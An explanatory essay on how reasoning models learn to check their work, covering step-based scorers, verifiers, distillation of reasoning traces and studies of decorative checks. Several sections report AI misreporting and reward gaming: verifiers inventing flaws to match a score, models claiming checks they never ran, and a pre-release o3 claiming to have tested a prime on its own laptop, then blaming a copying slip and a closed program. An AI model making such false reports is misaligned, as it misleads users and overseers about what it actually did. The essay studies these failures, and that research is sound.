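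The answer-based scorer agreed with people's labels for the steps 85% of the time, even higher than its 77% agreement with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not carry over to other subjects. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but elsewhere bad behavior can raise the score, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. In programming, a false claim that all tests pass doesn't make the patch itself any worse.

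Imitation did well in this experiment, probably because a written solution to a school problem, unlike a radiologist's "unchanged", contains nearly everything that supports its answer. There is also little sign that rewarding correct answers makes the reasoning worse. When the model trained by imitation was then trained on its own correct answers, the share with a wrong step went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference well within the noise.

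### Eight hundred thousand labelled steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more step labels, on harder problems from the MATH set, for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled each step of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for doubtful cases, such as a valid step that was a poor suggestion. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, and for nearly all of the data they stopped at the first wrong step.

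The researchers mostly chose solutions that their current scorer rated highly but that reached the wrong answer, because the scorer must have missed a mistake in each. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

The step-based scorer gives each step a probability of being correct and multiplies these together:

$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

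One bad step therefore gives the whole solution a low score. Twenty steps at 0.99 give a score of 0.82, and lowering one of them to 0.10 reduces the score to 0.08. The answer-based scorer gives a single probability for the whole solution. To compare the scorers, the researchers had the model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. For each problem, they took the solution each scorer rated highest and used a program to check its final answer.

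The step-based scorer picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. It clearly beat the answer-based scorer, which was only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from exams too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, with 100 solutions to choose from for each question, the step-based scorer was right on 72.9%, the answer-based scorer on 63.8%, and the most common answer on 61.3%.

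The two scorers had learned from different solutions, which made the comparison unfair. The researchers therefore repeated it with small models that all learned from the same solutions, using the large step-based scorer in place of human labellers, and the models trained on step labels again performed better.

Lightman and colleagues didn't use either scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions, and they measured only whether the final answers were right. Their experiment shows that a scorer trained on steps is better than one trained on answers at finding a right answer among many attempts. They didn't repeat Uesato and colleagues' count of wrong steps in solutions with right answers.

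The scorer also made mistakes. It accepted a solution that says a sequence visibly repeats every 12 terms, when the sequence repeats every 10. The solution lists 14 terms, and the eleventh to fourteenth match the first four.

### Why developers moved away from scoring steps

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its model, trained without a step scorer, solved 97.3% of the same 500 problems on a typical single attempt. DeepSeek started from a much stronger model than OpenAI had in 2023, so this isn't a fair comparison between the two kinds of feedback, but it did show that a developer could get very far without judging steps. A preliminary version, R1-Zero, was rewarded only for correct results and for following a format, and its score on a 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

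DeepSeek had tried step scoring early on and lists it among its unsuccessful attempts. Steps were hard to define in general reasoning, and it was hard to tell whether a step was right. Models may not label steps well enough, and there are too many steps for people to label by hand. DeepSeek also expected *reward hacking*, in which the model in training learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Retraining the scorer to keep up would take more computing power and complicate the process. DeepSeek still thought step scorers were good at ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

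*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) gives an example of a scoring mistake that a model could exploit. One step in a solution requires a number to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, but the scorer gave that step 0.973. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many ways of rewarding steps it tested helped, with three sizes of model and two datasets.

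Developers can label steps without people, but this partly brings back the original problem. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many continuations reach the right answer. A model could easily get from "there are 2 days in a day" to the right answer, 12, nearly every time, and that step would then count as reliable.

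Scoring only answers has drawbacks too. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that reach right answers on science benchmarks by guessing and testing the guess instead of deriving it. The paper conjectures that rewards for final answers encourage this, since a guess that works gets the same reward as a derivation and a higher one than giving up, but it hasn't tested this by training models differently.

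Some recent methods therefore return to judging the reasoning, but in ways that are harder to exploit. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps step scores but adjusts them so that wrong solutions as a group gain nothing from sounding fluent. In *PRIME* (2026), another model judges whether the reasoning is valid and the answer is right. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 41.7% accuracy, compared with 37.1% when rewarded for answers alone.

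### A verifier, and a check on the verifier

Answer scoring doesn't work for proofs, which often have no final number to compare. Later in 2025, DeepSeek went back to judging reasoning, this time with a judge that read the whole argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a *verifier*, a model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a broadly sound one with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and training rewarded the verifier for matching their scores.

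This left a loophole, because if the mathematicians had given a proof 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by also giving it 0 and inventing the flaws. This is the face-mask problem again, with the score as the right answer and the list of flaws as the bad working. It is also fairly close to a false report of a check, since the verifier reports finding flaws that aren't there.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a *meta-verifier*, a model that reads the verifier's analysis and judges whether the flaws it reports exist and justify the score. They trained it on analyses that mathematicians had graded. When its judgment became part of the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate. But the quality figures come from the meta-verifier, and the verifier was trained to raise its ratings, so some of this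 rise was to be expected.

When the researchers asked the proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Either imitation or rewards for right answers could explain this.

The researchers then rewarded accurate self-assessment. If the response has the right format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

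where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gives itself and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment, also between 0 and 1. With a self-assessment of top quality, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and nothing if it rates it as perfect. It earns the most by finding and fixing the flaw, so the reward encourages it to look for flaws before it answers.

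The formula does less to encourage the model to report doubt honestly. Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to its proof being perfect and 40% to its being worthless. Leaving $m$ aside, claiming a score of 1 adds 0.144 to its expected reward, claiming 0.5 adds 0.12 and claiming 0 adds 0.096. Claiming a perfect proof therefore gives the highest expected reward, despite the 40% chance that the proof is worthless.

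The finished model was good at judging its own proofs. Out of 32 attempts at a hard problem, the one it rated highest got a much better score from the verifier than the average attempt. For the hardest contests, it started with 64 proofs per problem and kept revising until one passed all 64 verification attempts or it had done 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it typically pointed out the real flaws in its proof.

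None of this shows that the model did the checking it described. The prompt lists a wrong solution that the model calls correct "without careful error checking" among the worst possible responses. The reward can penalize both the wrong solution and the false claim that it is correct. But if the proof is right, a model that skipped the checking and wrote a convincing assessment gets the full reward. For correct steps, the prompt also instructs the model to "explain why you initially doubted their correctness". A model that never doubted a step has to invent a doubt to comply. The meta-verifier can judge whether the explanation is mathematically sound, but not whether the doubt occurred.

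### A true statement and a check that happened

One problem in the appendix to *Let's Verify Step by Step* shows how much step labels cover. The task is to find an odd number $t$ between 0 and 23 such that $t(t+2)$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23. The answer is 17, because $17 \times 19 = 323 = 14 \times 23 + 1$.

One of the model's solutions contains an algebra mistake that leads to $t = 1$. The check that follows substitutes 1 into the original equation, gets $1 \times 3$, and gives the remainder as 1, "which is true". The remainder is actually 3, so the check should have exposed the mistake.

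The scorer gave this solution a low score because it detected the algebra mistake. A human labeller would have stopped at that mistake and never reached the false check. A final check matters most when there is an earlier mistake, but these labels usually end at that mistake. Most labelled final checks came at the end of solutions with no mistake so far, where "it works" would nearly always be true. A scorer trained on such labels might learn that reports of successful checks are usually correct.

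Lightman and colleagues describe guess-and-check as a common place for a model to claim that a guess works when it doesn't. In a correct solution to the same problem, the scorer judged several guesses correctly. That solution ends by stating that 17 satisfies the original equation, but it doesn't show the multiplication. A labeller who multiplies 17 by 19 can confirm the statement, but still can't tell whether the model did the multiplication or just wrote a sentence that usually comes at the end of such solutions.

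In mathematics this often doesn't matter, because the labeller can repeat the check herself. But if a report said "all tests pass" and she had no terminal or transcript, she would have to judge that sentence by how competent the rest of the report looked, and a scorer trained on her labels would learn to do the same. Process supervision can therefore make the visible steps sounder, as it did in the word-problem experiment, but it doesn't show that anyone ran a check outside the text.

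To check a report of tests, the scorer would need to read the transcript or run the tests itself. Mathematicians can now check proofs in a similar way.

### Proofs that a program checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The author writes a proof as code, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. By 2026 AI developers relied on it heavily. According to the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI announced a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and fully formulated that solution in Lean. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes Lean as the supreme verifier for reinforcement learning in mathematics, where it can supply the reward in place of a human judge.

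The largest case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean code that he had made with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so nobody could have checked the proof by reading it.

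"The proof is checked in Lean" is itself a report of a check and can mislead. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about such a claim. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, answered them within a day. Each question has a counterpart for the programmer's sales-tax change.

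| Question about the proof | How people answered it | Counterpart for "all tests pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the real hypothesis? | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib | Do the tests cover what the shop needs? |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Did the whole suite run? |
| Does it prove that statement and not another one? | Two programs compared its theorem with a separate copy of the statement | Did the suite test this change, with nobody altering the tests? |
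| Is the proof valid, or does it rely on a bug in Lean? | Several independent checkers examined the exported proof | Does the testing program work? |

Asking whether the proof establishes the right statement guards against a changed definition or added assumption deep inside the 17 million lines, which could make a false proof appear to work. *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes this danger and reports that one independent checker accepted the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof in under 28 minutes.

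Several checkers are necessary because any one can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that discoveries of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked briefly in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. But he wrote a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

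People still have to read the statement, because no program can decide whether a formal definition matches what mathematicians mean by it. They also want to understand the argument, which Torres notes the checks don't explain. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes both human and machine review of an August result about the Riemann zeta function. Two of the company's mathematicians examined Claude's work, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean version that passed one of the comparison programs later used on the Riemann proof.

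A Lean proof doesn't depend on its author's word, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check. But when Lean supplies the reward in training, the reward covers only the code. A model could add a note saying it had also tested the theorem on the first thousand cases, and the proof would compile whether or not the note was true.

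## Copying a stronger model's answers, then its reasoning

A developer who wants to train on an expert's reasoning as well as the result can use a stronger model as the expert, because a model can write out its reasoning for every problem. But the people who trained models to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 mostly had only its answers, so they were again training on finished work.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on about 87,000 examples of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which were which. They rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

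However, Meta's LLaMA 13B got worse at answering factual questions after it learned to imitate ChatGPT. Its score on Natural Questions, a set of such questions, fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The copies didn't improve on the coding or general knowledge tests either.

The copies had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copy did too 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. ChatGPT used a list again only 83% of the time when asked the same question twice. GPT-4 judged that 98% of the copy's answers had an authoritative tone, up from 57%. In one example, the copy was asked how one learning algorithm improves on another. Its answer had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much like ChatGPT's, but the content was completely wrong.

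Style transfers easily because every training example shows all of it, but each example contains only a little of the knowledge that made ChatGPT's answers correct. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the model on 6,000 examples that closely resembled the test questions, its score rose to 27%. They also warned, as Schulman and Gao had argued, that copying a more knowledgeable model teaches the student to guess. ChatGPT's confident tone was probably some evidence that an answer was right, but the same tone in the copy was much weaker evidence.

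### Copying the reasoning

Later work has mostly superseded these results. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with its full reasoning traces, along with smaller models fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Other researchers soon made their own R1 copies. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 R1 traces for mathematics and coding problems. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 5 of 30 problems to 17, and its coding score rose from 48.9% to 57.0%.

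This student started out much stronger than LLaMA 13B, and its training covered only two subjects, so the comparison with 2023 is rough. Still, copying clearly improved accuracy as well as style this time. The student also began to write phrases such as "Wait, but" and "Alternatively", as R1 does.

To find out which parts of a trace the student learns from, Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and damaged them in various ways. They trained a fresh copy of the Qwen model on each version.

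| Traces used for training | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Only traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits random | 64.2% |
| No phrases such as "wait" | 63.0% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Two-thirds of the steps missing | 53.5% |
| All steps missing, with only the written solution left | 49.5% |

The paper's table gives 56.7% for the untrained model, but the four scores behind that figure average 54.2%. One AIME problem changes these averages by 0.8 points, so the differences among the top few scores may not mean much, but the drop from shuffling or deleting steps is much larger.

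The student's learning depended on each step following from the one before. Removing the words that introduce a check made little difference. The student also learned nearly as much from traces that ended in a wrong answer, where any checking had failed to correct the error.

The student trained on examples with two-thirds of the steps missing used words like "wait" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but scored no better than the untrained model. A likely reason is that many of its training examples contained a "wait" without the mistake or doubt that had prompted it. The student could learn when such words tend to appear, but not what to do after writing them. This is probably the clearest example so far of imitation training making a model appear to check its work without improving its answers.

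### Learning the habit, and losing it

A copied habit can also become useful later, during reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, the same reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from failed attempts more often than Llama.

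The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on examples of such behavior, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did about as well as Qwen, even when every example ended in a wrong solution. When the examples contained only placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so the extra length alone didn't explain the improvement.

In this experiment, the model learned its reasoning habits by imitation, and reinforcement learning strengthened the ones that helped. Checking and backtracking became more common, while working backwards from the target became less common. But in Countdown, a check is easy to make because the numbers and the target are in the prompt, and making it raises the score. Where the score doesn't depend on checking, reinforcement learning might do nothing to keep the checks genuine.

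Gandhi and colleagues also noticed that Qwen's checks became harder to see. Early on, it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one solution after another until one worked. It was presumably still comparing each result with the target, so counting written checks can miss real checks as well as include remarks that check nothing.

Copying can also remove a model's habit of checking its work. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the products of chemical reactions, using reasoning traces from Kimi K3, a larger model. Before training, all of the Qwen model's traces contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". Only 11% of Kimi K3's traces did, and after training on them, the Qwen model's share fell to 13%.

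The student's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%. But when the researchers asked it to consider alternatives before answering, it used 2.4 times as many of these phrases and its accuracy didn't improve. Further training on its own correct answers raised accuracy to 42.8%, but made it more likely to abandon a right answer when challenged. Telling it that its answer was wrong, whether or not that was true, lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points before this further training and by 9.2 points after it.

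The teacher may have backtracked so rarely because the researchers asked for concise traces, or because it could see the correct product while writing. Seeing the answer may not be harmful in itself. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* traced the damage mainly to the instruction to argue towards the answer.

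### How often a check changes the answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what reasoning models do after they first reach an answer. The researchers collected 3,427 attempts at mathematics problems from each of eight models, including three trained on R1's traces. Another model marked every line that proposed an answer, and the researchers counted everything between one proposed answer and the next as a reflection.

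More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different method. They had GPT-5 label individual steps in traces from four models, and found that 85–95% of the steps that rechecked earlier work only confirmed it. By interrupting rechecks that had rarely helped in similar situations, they cut the text by up to 20% while keeping accuracy about the same. Both studies also found that the models reflected more on easier problems, where there is less to correct.

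A check that confirms an answer can still be useful. The programmer's second test run didn't change her code, but it could have. Most of these models' first answers were correct, so the wrong ones are more informative. For one 8-billion-parameter model, Kang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7% with full traces and 80.9% when a program stopped the model at its first answer. If the program found first answers reliably, about 19 in every 100 were wrong, and further reflection was a weak but useful check that corrected about four of them, net of any right answers it spoiled.

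Kang and colleagues also tested whether models can learn to correct themselves by copying corrections. They made six versions of the traces, cut off after the first through the sixth proposed answer, and trained students on equal amounts of text from each. Students trained on the longest version scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest. Almost all of the gain came from better first answers, and later corrections contributed only 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections helped by showing the students more ways to solve each problem.

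In a second experiment, they varied the share of training traces that corrected a wrong answer, from none to all. If copying corrections taught students to correct mistakes, they should have done so more often as this share rose. A Llama student's chance of following a wrong answer with a right one was 5.0% when no traces included a correction and 5.3% when all of them did. A Qwen student's chance fell from 4.1% to 3.6%. This fits Ye and colleagues' result on school word problems, where light fine-tuning on corrected mistakes did not teach models to correct mistakes.

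Direct practice at checking may work better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to judge their own solutions, and they became much better at noticing and correcting mistakes during their reasoning.

Looking only at what happens after the first answer also misses many checks. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to map how each step in 1,260 traces depended on earlier ones. Reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and their final answer about six times. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the new version was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. The corrected version was also four times as likely to contribute to a correct final answer.

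The models' comments on their own work also gave some indication of whether it was right. Steps they commented on favorably were right 78% of the time, and steps they criticized were right 46% of the time. Another model made most of these judgments. None of the reasoning models had learned by copying traces, so copied checks may not work as well. Still, the results are strong evidence that not all such phrases are filler.

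### Deleting or altering a check

Suppose a model works out that 14 boxes of 12 eggs contain 168 eggs, then writes, "Check: 10 × 12 = 120, 4 × 12 = 48, total 168." If a researcher deleted the check and made the model answer immediately, it would probably still answer 168, because that number is already in the text. This would show that the model didn't need the check to get this answer, but a check is rarely needed when the work is already correct.

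A better test is to change the first result to 158 and leave the correct check in place. If the model uses the check, it should notice the disagreement and answer 168. If it answers 158, the check had no effect. The researcher can also change the total in the check to see whether the model then gives a wrong answer.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, turned this idea into a score. They made small random changes to the numbers in a trace, stopped the model after a given step and measured how probable it considered its original answer. The score for a step is

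$$T = \tfrac12\left(|p_{11} - p_{10}| + |p_{01} - p_{00}|\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the original answer. The first subscript is 1 if the earlier text is intact and 0 if it is altered. The second gives the same information about the step itself.

Suppose that altering the egg check lowers the probability of 168 from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier text is intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when the earlier text is wrong. The score is then $\frac12(0.01 + 0.40) = 0.205$. If the check were tested only with the earlier text intact, it would look almost useless.

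Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% of those by Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. All three models were released in 2026. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers, and the model gave the wrong answer even though the trace still contained a correct check.

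In many such cases the model could have used the check. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on influential and decorative steps. Then, while the model processed a check it had been ignoring, they pushed its activity towards the pattern seen on influential steps. At best, this corrected about 51% of the wrong answers.

The scores are still only a rough guide. A step may score low because another step contains the same information. The method altered only numbers, so it could miss a check expressed in words. The edited traces contain text the model wouldn't have written, and the model may treat them differently. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as approximate. But accuracy mostly held up when they removed the half of the steps with the lowest scores, so many of those steps probably contributed little.

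### Reading the answer before the model writes it

Another approach leaves the text unchanged and looks for signs that the model has already settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through a trace. On general knowledge questions, the probe could often predict R1's answer almost from the start, while R1 was still comparing the options in its trace. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's confidence.

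On graduate-level science questions, the probe's predictions improved at about the same pace as the written argument, so the model seemed to be using the reasoning to reach its answer. The same was true of small models trained on R1's traces. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's predictions on the general knowledge questions started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A copied trace may therefore matter more to a weak student than to its teacher, because the student can't get the answer without it.

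Boppana and colleagues also compared traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout with all the others. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations occurred in 2.0% of steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the others. The researchers conclude that these moments track real uncertainty. I'd make a weaker claim, because the moments were still almost half as common when the model had apparently settled on an answer, and they didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

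*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps that its method had already flagged as suspect, drawn from 314 traces. The model's preferred answer did not change during any of these steps. The paper argues that real checking would have changed at least a few answers. Because the steps were preselected, the result is weak evidence of how often checks in general are empty.

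When a model starts writing its reasons, it may also have already decided whether to run a check. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied decisions about using a tool, such as a program the model can call, and could often predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Changing the model's internal activity reversed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision. If this also happens in coding agents, a sentence such as "this change is too small to need testing" may be a justification written after the decision to skip the tests.

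### A useful habit that is often wasted

These results can be read in two ways. The first is that a model learns a useful procedure by copying the form of checking. A model that has learned to stop, question a step and try again will sometimes catch a mistake, even if it learned this from traces that ended in wrong answers. The experiments with Llama on Countdown support this, as do the corrections that Lee and colleagues found in the middle of traces.

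On the second reading, much of the checking has no effect on the answer. The model writes "let me double-check" because reasoning traces usually contain such phrases, and then repeats the answer it already had. The best evidence for this reading is the student trained on traces with most of the steps missing, along with the cases where researchers altered the earlier text and models ignored correct checks.

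Both readings can be true of the same model, and I think they usually are. A habit of checking can raise average accuracy even when most individual checks have no effect. The higher average is little help to someone relying on a particular answer, because the words "I checked this" look the same whether or not the check had any effect.

The reasoning text can also help a model without describing what the model did. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs all the earlier numbers to calculate 42, but those numbers don't show how it did the calculation. A phrase such as "let me double-check" may work in the same way.

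Imitation alone is hard to blame for the decorative part. Kang and colleagues found that most reflections confirmed the model's earlier answer, both in models that had copied traces and in models trained with reinforcement learning. The R1 copies also mix the two causes, because they imitated a model that had acquired much of its style through rewards for right answers. If those rewards left R1 with some empty checks, the copies would have learned them along with the useful ones.

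A check seems to work much better when it brings in outside information that can correct the model than when the model only rereads its own reasoning. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), agents that could run commands almost always tested their work, and their accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between their first complete attempt and their final one.

### When the developer withholds the trace

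Some developers show only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning, partly because a full trace would help others copy the model. A student trained on this output is in a similar position to the ChatGPT copies of 2023. The last row of the table from Li and colleagues suggests how much it loses. Their student saw a complete written solution with a detailed explanation, but none of the reasoning that came before it, and scored 49.5%, almost five points lower than with no training.

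A summary could also mention a check without showing it. Suppose that in the full trace, the teacher substitutes an answer into an equation, finds a mistake, corrects it and substitutes again. The summary might include only the sentence "I verified the result by substitution." The teacher did verify the result, but the student sees the sentence without the calculation, just as a model trained on the programmer's change description sees "all tests pass" without the test run. If the imitation hypothesis is right, the student should learn to write the sentence more reliably than it learns to do the substitution.

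A researcher could test this by training one student on full traces and another on summaries of the same traces, then counting how often each claims a check that its reasoning doesn't contain. No published experiment seems to have done this.

Developers can also release an altered version of the trace. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares a model's ordinary traces with versions changed to make them less useful for copying. One method usually kept the full logic of the solution but removed most of the hesitation, backtracking and repetition, so the result resembles a textbook solution. A student model trained on such traces might learn sound mathematics, but it would get few examples of what to do when a step goes wrong.

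Withholding traces also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a reported check happened. Someone who reads "I verified the result" in a summary can't look for the check in the trace or alter the check to see whether it mattered. Most of the evidence about empty checks therefore comes from models that anyone can download, and Lee and colleagues caution that closed models might behave differently. Developers of closed models could run the same tests on the full traces and publish how often a summary mentions a check that the trace doesn't contain.

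## o3 and the laptop it did not have

Outsiders can't read the full reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3. In April 2025 the research nonprofit Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, in which Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues found that this early version often described actions it had never taken. They could establish this without seeing the traces because they had given the model no tool for running code, so any claim that it had run code was false.

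People at Transluce collected more than 1,000 conversations with o3. They wrote the user's side of some, and an AI agent instructed to probe o3 wrote the rest. They then searched the transcripts with Docent, a Transluce tool that uses language models to find unusual behavior in large sets of transcripts. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and to have copied the results into its reply. The questions were meant to bring out odd behavior, so this count doesn't show how often o3 made such claims in ordinary use.

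### The lost prime number

In one conversation, the user asked for a random 512-bit prime number, which is about 155 digits long. Only about one in 355 numbers of that size is prime, so a guess will almost certainly be wrong. The usual method is to have a computer generate random candidates and test each one. In the standard Miller–Rabin test, a number that isn't prime has at most a 1/4 chance of passing each round, so fewer than one in a million such numbers will pass ten rounds.

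o3 gave a number and claimed to have tested it with code. When the user questioned this, it cited overwhelming statistical evidence that the number was prime, but it wasn't. When the user pointed that out, o3 insisted that it had found a real prime and blamed a slip in copying the number from the terminal to the chat. The user asked for the real prime. o3 replied that it had closed the Python program, so the number was lost.

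A programmer could have truthfully made each of these statements. Together, they make the original claim harder to disprove, because a copying slip would explain the wrong number and a closed program would explain why nobody can see the right one. An honest mistake seems unlikely, because o3 had run no code and so had no test result to misread.

Transluce found that o1 and o3-mini, two earlier OpenAI reasoning models, made similar claims. The reasoning models as a group made them more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't write a reasoning trace first. All of these models learned from large amounts of human text, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trains or runs its reasoning models.

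### A weekend of reading

After the release, users found o3 inventing other human experiences. It told one user that it had spent a weekend reading documents, although the work had taken 36 seconds. Another user asked where to get oatmeal, and o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm details about a café.

In making the weekend claim, o3 seems to have been improvising what a human assistant would say and filling in plausible details, much as the chatbot Gros and colleagues studied copied claims about human lives. A person given the same documents might truthfully have said it. The claim makes little sense as a lie, because nobody would believe it and a model as capable as o3 could presumably have predicted that. Lying would also have gained nothing, since most users would rather wait 36 seconds than a weekend.

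The laptop claim fits this pattern less neatly. It is just as impossible for o3, and a programmer could just as easily say it truthfully, but a user who believes it will trust the number more. So o3, or a version of it in training, could have benefited from making the claim.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on o3's successor, suggests a slightly different role for imitation. Models may learn some deception in pretraining, the first and largest stage of imitation training, "reflecting deceptive text from training data". But models can also learn to make false claims by imitating truthful text. If a programmer truthfully writes on a forum that she ran some code on her laptop, her sentence becomes false when a model without a laptop copies it.

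Imitation does not easily explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 made fewer such claims, since they had also learned from programmers' forum posts. Developers may normally train these claims away when they turn a model into an assistant, and o3 may have received less of this training or lost some of its effect during reinforcement learning. This explanation could well be right, but it means that imitation accounts for the wording of the claims and not for why o3 made so many.

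### What a grader might have believed

The argument from the weekend claim assumes that o3 had to convince the user. In training, its answers had to score well with a grader, which for open-ended tasks is often another model with a list of criteria. If one criterion is that the answer should rest on careful research, and the grader is given only the answer, a sentence about a weekend of reading might earn points even though no user would believe it. o3 could then keep making such claims in real conversations, where they are useless.

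OpenAI describes a similar process in the system card. Models may learn to be overconfident, cheat or trick fallible graders, because attempts that succeed earn a high reward. OpenAI acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions and invented past experiences, but doesn't connect the laptop claims to any particular grader.

o3's prime number answer would be unlikely to earn such a reward. A program can test a 155-digit number almost instantly, so a grader that could run one would have rejected the answer however well o3 described its tests. If reward was the cause, o3 would have had to learn the habit on tasks that are harder to check and then apply it to this one.

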